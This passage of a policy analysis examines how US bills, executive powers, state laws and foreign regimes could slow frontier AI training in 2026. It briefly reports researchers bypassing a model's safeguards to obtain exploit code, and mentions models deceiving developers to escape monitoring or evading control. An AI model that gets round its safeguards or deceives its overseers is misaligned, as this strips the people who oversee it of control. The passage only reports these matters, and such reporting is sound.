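Three less drastic bills were under consideration in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) found in *The strongest AI bills yet* that they have a similar structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia wrote it with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release and also before internal use, which ordinary release approval doesn't cover. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

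The draft also contains the first clause in any federal bill to directly address pacing. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, which would presumably include computing power. As a hypothetical example, if a developer planned to quadruple its training compute every year and CAISI limited it to doubling, after two years it would be using a quarter of the compute it had planned.

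CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. But the bill would only allow CAISI to use its powers over growth and oversight, not require it to. CAISI answers to the commerce secretary and therefore to the president, so a president who opposed slowing down could sign the bill and never have CAISI use those powers.

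Rep. Sara Jacobs described the emergency authority as a way to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That authority would take effect almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of software tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time. Hashim and colleagues call the delay the bill's biggest problem.

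The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would create a licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. Outside bodies called independent verification organizations would do the evaluations. The requirement might slow releases less than one would expect, because the Trump administration already vets models informally. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration's framework is "voluntary" in name only. The main effect of Schiff's bill could be to stop a later president from dropping this vetting.

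The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It began in June as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the draft would require large developers to write and carry out plans to address risks before releasing new models, and to report critical safety incidents. The draft would also give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, mainly to work on voluntary standards. On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors, two from each party, introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill is H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026).

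The July bill added emergency orders. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), explains that a developer could contest an order by asking for a fast hearing, where the commerce secretary would have to justify it, and then by going to the federal courts in Washington, D.C. The fine for defying an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, about 5% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. Willful violations would also be crimes, which executives would probably fear more than the fine.

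According to the summary, these orders would have been the "exclusive means" by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could have made a slowdown harder, because a president who wanted to halt a model on those grounds would have lost every other legal route.

Trahan published a summary of a revised version on November 19. Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined the new bill.

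An emergency order under any of these bills is poorly suited to slowing the whole field. It stops one model that an official can show to be dangerous, but other developers can continue, and the company concerned may be able to train a different model. Limits on growth, by contrast, would apply before anyone could identify a particular danger.

### Testing, monitoring and kill switches

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, is harder to classify. It would set up a program in the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes mandatory testing before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Having to wait for test results would slow a developer somewhat, but certification and licensing could have a larger effect later. The text on Congress.wiki also calls for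 a plan that uses the test results to recommend certification procedures and licensing requirements, which Congress would still have to vote on.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, want powerful models to have a "kill switch" and want to give the Department of Homeland Security the power to order shutdowns. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a kill switch that companies would control, so it wouldn't slow a developer that wanted to continue.

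The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a transparency bill that would direct CAISI to track how AI systems research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. This would provide some of the measurements needed for a limit, but the bill would not impose one. It grew out of a stronger demand in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed in July by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development.

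Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill in the fall. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A regulator could rarely prove all of this in advance, so the power would probably affect very few releases.

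### Why Congress did not act in September

On September 10, two days before Amodei's call to slow down, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Talks on the bill had stopped by the end of September.

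Republican leaders saw little need to hurry. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted Speaker Mike Johnson saying that companies could choose to slow down on their own, but that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Without the support of either man, Republican senators had little reason to take a difficult vote just before an election. They did not discuss the subject in detail at their policy lunch on September 15.

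Supporters of regulation were also divided over what to pass. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed a light-touch approach and said she would not accept an override of state laws in return for a weak federal standard. On September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026). They asked, at minimum, for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The Senate draft did not give states that freedom.

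Meanwhile, Congress had little time left to consider several competing bills. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on theirs, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. He thought anything broader "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably until January, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.

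On September 29, the Commerce Committee's chair, Ted Cruz, and his Democratic negotiating partner, Amy Klobuchar, confirmed that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said the two sides didn't yet agree on the bill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Despite wide discussion of the problem and several proposals in September, there was no text that both parties and the president would accept.

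### What the states passed

State legislatures acted sooner, after dropping the clauses most likely to slow AI development. California's SB 1047, from 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a safety protocol and be able to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings.

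The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that after the veto, state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. An earlier version would also have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

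New York's RAISE Act was weakened more before it became law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the rest closer to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was about $1 million every eight minutes. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

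Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). California had dropped such a requirement. The Illinois audits begin in 2028. An auditor can find that a company broke its own rules but can't order it to stop training.

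These laws could still slow a developer in one case, when its own published framework commits it to pausing if a model reaches some level of danger. California can fine a large developer for failing to follow its framework, which makes that commitment partly enforceable. But the company chooses what to promise and may revise the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

### The fight over preemption

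Preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal ones, matters to a slowdown because the only American laws written specifically for frontier developers are state laws. In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban was at risk in the Senate under the Byrd rule, which keeps most non-budget provisions out of such bills. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore made compliance a condition of receiving certain federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported. Amodei called the ten-year ban "too blunt".

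On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. That vote exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise had just collapsed and supporters gained nothing by voting for a moratorium that was certain to fail. The idea survived in an executive order Trump signed in December 2025, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and again used broadband money as leverage.

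The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan shortened the ban to three years and limited it to laws on the development of AI models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the main state measures, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could preempt several state laws, including all three frontier laws. If courts agreed with DLA Piper's reading, the ban would remove the binding rules that already exist.

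In return, states would have received federal rules that were stronger in some places and weaker in others. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that developers would have had to report some incidents that had not caused actual harm. But the draft's definition of an incident left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

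Federal bills since then have proposed less preemption of state law. The July bill had a narrower version, and the three bills current in December would not override stronger state laws. States could therefore still pass a law that slows AI development, and the president couldn't veto it. The December bills also lack what the industry and many Republicans most wanted from federal legislation, which may help explain why Obernolte has not joined Trahan's new bill.

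### The European Union's delays

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before any American state had a frontier law. Rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It argued that companies needed more time because the technical standards weren't ready.

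That proposal did not postpone the duties most relevant to frontier AI. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's power to enforce these rules was due to begin in August 2026. It includes requiring a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which meets the test for a slowing law. But the Commission can only keep a model off the European market, so an American developer could continue training at home and selling everywhere else.

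*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes state and international rules as converging on published safety frameworks. This consensus is mostly about transparency, so a federal disclosure law is easier to write than a limit on AI development.

### What a slowing bill must clear after January 2027

Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 will expire that day. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but it gets a new number and starts again without its earlier cosponsors or committee work.

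Frontier AI bills first go to committee, usually Energy and Commerce in the House, where Trahan is a member, and Commerce in the Senate. A bill that creates a department or changes liability law may also have to go through other committees. Each committee's chair decides which bills get a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it. If Democrats took control of the Senate, Cantwell would be in line to replace Cruz as chair of Senate Commerce, which should help bills with independent testing and hurt any that override state laws.

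The Senate's 60-vote threshold is harder to meet. Democrats will need Republican votes, and so far only one House Republican has sponsored the SAFE AI Act. Hawley might plausibly support mandatory testing, but he has described his bill as a way to formalize what the administration already does, which falls short of a limit on growth. Budget bills need only a simple majority, but the Byrd rule that threatened the state moratorium would probably also keep a limit on AI training out of a budget bill.

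A bill that passes Congress goes to Trump, who opposes strong regulation. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Congress overrode one of his ten first-term vetoes, which was of the annual defense bill. Members sometimes attach unrelated measures to that bill because few of them want to vote against military pay, so this may be the best way to pass an AI law that Trump dislikes. But this tactic tends to favor short, modest provisions that the defense committees will accept.

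The SAFE AI Act wouldn't bring limits quickly even if it became law. If Trump signed it on July 1, 2027, and its 18-month delay were unchanged, most of its provisions would take effect on January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next president took office. That president's appointees would decide whether to set any bounds on growth.

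## Could a government halt AI training with powers it already has?

On June 12, 2026, the US government used a 2018 export-control law to take two frontier models offline within hours. Stopping a training run would be harder, because Congress has never passed a law for that purpose and a president would have to use one written for something else. A determined president could probably still halt frontier training in the United States for several weeks, since companies tend to comply before challenging an order and courts take time.

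### The June directive

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and anyone could use it, while only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use Mythos. That Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

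The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, while Anthropic said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

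Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a license, effective immediately. The department has sent such notices fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied on two provisions. One covers military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including Russia and China, although his order covered all foreign nationals. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

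A rule about foreigners stopped all use of the models because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, and many customers reach the models through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the controls could apply to any internal tool or automated agent that passes requests to the models. Individuals who willfully break these rules face up to 20 years in prison, so Anthropic had good reason not to guess who was a foreign national. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

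It is doubtful whether using a model online is an export at all. Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control:

- The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fit export law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model.
- Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed for, say, a cyberattack tool.
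- Access to the running model is the hardest to fit. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them.

The Harvard Law Review essay adds that the Commerce Department itself said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The department's best reply is that people can copy a model through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts the version of software that runs on a computer, even though people can reverse-engineer the software from it.

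### What ended it

The government restored access to Mythos for approved US organizations on June 26 and lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after the letter. By then, Anthropic had trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also increases the number of harmless coding requests that get blocked.

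Besides a software fix, the government gained commitments from Anthropic. In the June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. Anthropic then promised officials expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with computing power for government testing. Some of this expanded on work the company was already doing. But the export dispute had given the administration roughly the kind of access that President Trump had made voluntary earlier that month.

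Nobody outside the negotiations knows what standard Anthropic had to meet. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and whether he had skipped the legally required consultation for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other public models had the same capabilities, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office. A government that intended to slow AI on principle would need to answer these questions, because every developer would ask them.

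### Why stopping access is easier than stopping training

The June order did not require Anthropic to stop training. Export law applies when technology passes to a foreign person, and a training run doesn't pass anything to customers. Switching off a popular model can even free chips for training the next one.

Restrictions on access are also easier to police than restrictions on training. Millions of users would notice if a banned model were still running, but few outsiders can enter the data centers where models are trained. R Street argues that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates of goods with serial numbers. The enormous chip clusters needed for training are a physical chokepoint, but many are already in the United States, so training on them doesn't require exporting anything.

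Employees are the main exception. Lutnick's order applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, and Rozenshtein notes that even a narrow control on weights would exclude workers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. If the department extended that rule to unfinished models and training code, companies would have to take many researchers off their most important projects. Training would slow, perhaps a great deal at some companies, but citizens and permanent residents could continue it.

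### The American powers one by one

A president who wanted to stop training directly would have to look beyond export controls. The main options have different triggers and different gaps.

| Power | What triggers it | Possible effect on training | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (2018) | A Commerce Department decision, with no emergency needed | Keeps foreign staff away from models and code | US citizens can keep training |
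| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | A declared emergency over a threat that is largely foreign | Blocks dealings in property with a foreign interest | Purely domestic work |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | A finding that national defense requires it | Diverts chips and data centers to other work | Its main purpose is to increase supply |
| Communications Act, section 706 (1934) | War or the threat of war, for wired networks | Closes communications facilities | A disconnected data center can keep training |
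| Supply-chain risk designation (procurement law) | A security risk in military purchasing | Deters cloud companies from serving a developer | Covers military contracts only |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the law behind most American sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency, the government can block or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". The emergency must involve a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Chinese theft of model weights might qualify, but it would be much harder to argue that an American model escaping from an American laboratory does. Officials could argue that the leading developers' foreign investors and customers have an interest in the companies' business, but a court might not accept that a small shareholding is an interest in a company's computers.

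IEEPA applies more easily to foreign customers who train models on US clouds. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. Banning these customers from training on US clouds would do little to slow the American developers that lead the field.

The Defense Production Act lets the president put defense orders ahead of others and allocate materials, services and facilities. In October 2023, President Biden used it in an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The requirement ended when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. It was the closest an American government has come to regulating frontier training itself, but it gave the government information and didn't stop any runs.

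The Defense Production Act is better known for increasing production, but officials have also used it to restrict other activity. In October 1950, during the Korean War, they banned new construction for amusement, including bowling alleys, to save building materials. A president could similarly declare advanced chips scarce and reserve them for cyber defense. To control a material's general distribution, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption. A court would probably question whether the military needed every frontier cluster in the country. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it.

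Section 706, which sounds the most drastic, lets the president close facilities for wire communication or put them under government control during a war or the threat of one, with compensation for the owners. A lawyer could argue that a data center is such a facility. However, disconnecting it from the network would mainly cut off its users. Training at a single site could largely continue because the chips exchange data inside the building, though a run spread over several sites would be disrupted more. No president has applied the power to the internet.

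### The supply-chain designation

The Pentagon used the last of these powers against Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over contract terms. The designation lets the military keep suppliers it considers a security risk out of sensitive systems, and the Pentagon had never before applied it to an American firm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic.

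Under that interpretation, the designation could have ended frontier training at Anthropic. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that the company depends on data centers owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that at least Amazon and Microsoft have military contracts. If they had stopped serving Anthropic, it could not have remained a frontier developer.

Anthropic argued that the law only stopped contractors from using its products in their work for the Pentagon, and the lawyers quoted at the time mostly agreed. Anthropic's predicted value on a market that tracks it fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. Traders evidently expected the cloud companies to keep serving Anthropic, which was still fighting the designation in court in June. Such a designation also applies to one supplier at a time, so it would be poorly suited to slowing a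 whole industry.

### What binds developers now

Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a system for examining frontier models before release. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* reports that the White House also said it was not conducting oversight of AI models because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

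Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic anyway. That didn't contradict the text of the June 2 order, because the department relied on a separate law and the order left agencies' existing powers alone. On June 26, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Fortune (2026) described OpenAI as having been forced to delay the full release. Even if the request was nominally voluntary, OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse after a rival's best models had been unavailable for two weeks.

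By August, the administration had shown its testing framework to a handful of companies but had not published it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that posed national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing said that neither "state-of-the-art capabilities" nor "national security risks" was clearly defined. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, senators warned that companies might adopt Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones. That risk gives any administration a reason to keep such cutoffs short.

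The Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump announced in October and intelligence director Jay Clayton heads, has made more public demands. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on October 16 that the group had told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". If the 120-day clock started that day, it ends in mid-February 2027. *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (The News International, 2026) reported that the group met on December 3 with executives from the six companies that accepted the White House accord, to set safety deadlines under the accord.

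None of this legally binds developers. An executive order directs federal agencies, the accord is only "morally binding", and the director of national intelligence oversees spy agencies, not companies. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization. FINRA, the equivalent for stockbrokers, can end a broker's career because federal law requires firms that deal with the public to join it. Without a similar law, an AI company could leave the new body at any time.

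Developers' binding legal duties come mostly from state transparency laws and any export license requirements the Commerce Department chooses to impose. The administration's informal power comes largely from the threat of those license requirements. A company that misses one of Clayton's deadlines breaks no law, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick could respond the same day with a letter requiring an export license.

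### What courts might do

The usual starting point for a legal challenge would be *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him about eight weeks later because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In a concurrence that judges still use, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidents' power is strongest when Congress has authorized their actions and weakest when they defy Congress. A halt on training would probably fall in between, because Congress has passed broad emergency laws but none that mentions AI training.

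The Supreme Court's tariff ruling makes IEEPA a less certain basis for a halt. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, in February 2026, the Court decided 6–3 that the act did not let the president impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for government actions of vast economic importance. Halting an industry with trillions of dollars in planned spending would surely qualify. But tariffs are taxes, and IEEPA never mentions taxes, while it does allow the president to "prohibit" transactions. The ruling therefore leaves more room for banning certain transactions than for imposing tariffs, provided there is a real foreign interest.

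Free speech is a stronger argument against restricting access than against stopping training. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and a judge relied partly on that exemption in September 2020 to block Trump's ban on TikTok downloads hours before it was due to begin. Harvard Law Review notes that the company Legion Legaltech raised the same argument against the Fable order in a June 23 suit. The government lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for the court to block. Although a model's answers look a lot like information, a training run is mostly computation that no one reads, and a limit on computing power wouldn't depend on what the finished model might say.

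A judge could also see an order against Anthropic alone as punishment for its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive, and Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models from other developers. An order that applied equally to all frontier developers would be easier to defend, though it would do more economic damage.

Export controls have one legal advantage, though it is most useful for the kind of order that has the least effect on training. Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the ordinary review that lets companies challenge a regulation as arbitrary. Companies can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their authority, but those cases are harder to win.

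### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission's power to take AI models off the European market is clearer than any American agency's authority over them, but it doesn't extend to halting training. The Commission can fine a developer that disobeys up to 3% of its annual worldwide revenue, which would be about $2 billion for Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue pace. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations of training compute. But the act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission may know that a large training run is coming and have no power to prevent it.

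Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers broader powers. If an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security is happening or about to happen, they can make regulations with almost the force of an act of Parliament, including bans on specified activities. They must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The maximum prison sentence for breaking the regulations is three months. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used these powers, even during the COVID-19 pandemic. Regulations made under the Act would apply to Google DeepMind's staff in London but not to Google's data centers abroad.

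China's government would need the least legal preparation to halt training. Its rules already require security reviews for public chatbots that can influence opinion, and its regulators often act before explaining why. In November 2020, they stopped the financial company Ant Group's record share offering two days before trading was to begin. From July 2021, they approved no new video games for more than eight months. Chinese courts would be very unlikely to overturn a halt the leadership wanted. A halt would be least reliable for military or secret projects, which the leadership might exempt.

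### Which power could work within days

An export-control letter is the fastest American option, since the one Lutnick sent in June took effect the same day. Such a letter would take researchers off a training run without ending it. To stop the run itself, a president would probably use the Defense Production Act to reserve the largest chip clusters for defense work and IEEPA to block cloud deals with a foreign connection. Government lawyers could draft both orders within days if the president insisted. Trump's opposition to strong regulation is a bigger obstacle than drafting time.

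If a developer sued, the halt would probably last between a few weeks and a few months. Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted about eight weeks. The tariffs, which the Supreme Court eventually found illegal, lasted about a year because appeals courts left them in place while the case continued. An AI halt would be more vulnerable in court than the tariffs were, because a developer could argue that no refund would repair the damage from each week of delay. But if the government had secret evidence of an immediate danger, few judges would want to be responsible for restarting the training run.

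The halt could last much longer if nobody sued. Anthropic and OpenAI might accept a short order that applied to everyone, because a government order would protect them from antitrust claims. Meta and Nvidia would have more reason to go to court. Since the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Trump v. CASA*, injunctions usually protect only the parties that sue, so Meta could win the right to resume training while its rivals were still stopped. The others would then probably sue too within days.

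## Could energy, permitting, copyright or liability rules slow AI indirectly?

Limits on electricity and building permits could probably slow frontier AI by a few months at most. Copyright and liability cases have so far cost the leading developers money but have not delayed them. Few of the people behind these efforts are trying to slow AI, and most want lower electricity bills, payment for authors or safer chatbots for children. But these routes to a slowdown don't require Congress to pass a new law, and a county board or a single judge can act alone.

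### How much delay a shortage would cause

Suppose that computing capacity grows by a factor *g* each year and that opposition leaves developers a fraction *s* short of what they would otherwise have had. They then reach any given level of capacity late by

*d* = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) / ln *g* years.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grows at the same rate, a lasting 20% shortfall delays it by about three months (ln(1.25)/ln(2.5) ≈ 0.24 years). A 5% shortfall causes a delay of about three weeks, and a 50% shortfall about nine months.

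Developers who are always 20% short of their planned capacity stay three months behind rather than falling further behind each year, and they catch up if the missing data centers open later. To make the delay grow, opponents would have to reduce the growth rate of capacity. If capacity only doubled each year, developers would need about four years to achieve the growth they now expect in three.

### Bans and moratoria on data centers

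A large data center needs suitable zoning, environmental permits and a connection to the electricity grid. Local governments usually control zoning, so residents can stop a project at a town meeting.

Many people oppose new data centers in their area. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey from February and March 2026, 49% of adults opposed them, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. YouGov's late spring poll for The Economist found 60% opposed and 24% in favor, though much of the difference may be because fewer people were neutral or undecided. Even among Republicans, 52% were opposed. But only 48% of all adults called new data centers bad for the country, so some of the opposition is about having one nearby.

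By August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data center construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Most of these moratoria last only while officials write standards, but they still add time and expense. Companies also find hundreds of local governments harder to lobby than a few statehouses. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes some local governments that now act before any developer has proposed a project. State legislatures could override local bans, as some have done for housing, but this is unlikely because data centers are so unpopular, according to Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026).

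New York has gone furthest of any state. On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) says the pause will last until the state finishes an environmental review. Hochul expects the review to take about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline. It exempts projects whose applications were already complete and those that need only local approval. The legislature had passed its own bill with a 20-megawatt threshold, and Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026) reported in early December that the bill was on its way to the governor.

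President Trump said Hochul had acted for political reasons (Combs, 2026, *Trump condemns New York's data centre ban amid AI boom*). The day after the order, Long and Webb (2026) reported in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* that AI advocates feared other Democrats would follow.

Few states had followed by the fall. As of July, according to S&P Global, lawmakers in 14 other states had considered bills to ban or delay data centers. Six of those bills had failed and one, Maine's, had been vetoed. A moratorium in Virginia would matter much more, because the state's northern suburbs have the world's largest concentration of data centers. Lawmakers there proposed moratoriums in October (Williamsburg Yorktown Daily, *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers*, 2026). In Washington State, the governor backed tighter regulation in early December, while environmental justice groups wanted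 a moratorium (Sundberg, *Ferguson Backs Data Center Regulations, Advocates Push Moratorium*, 2026).

Most state laws are milder. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard 2026) counted 47 data center measures that states had adopted by the end of July. Sixteen imposed new regulations and nine cut back incentives. Congress had passed none. The strictest federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would halt data center construction until Congress adopted comprehensive AI safety laws and broad labor protections. Unlike the state measures, it uses limits on data centers to press for regulation of AI itself, but it would face the same filibuster and veto as a direct limit on training.

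### What the counts of blocked projects include

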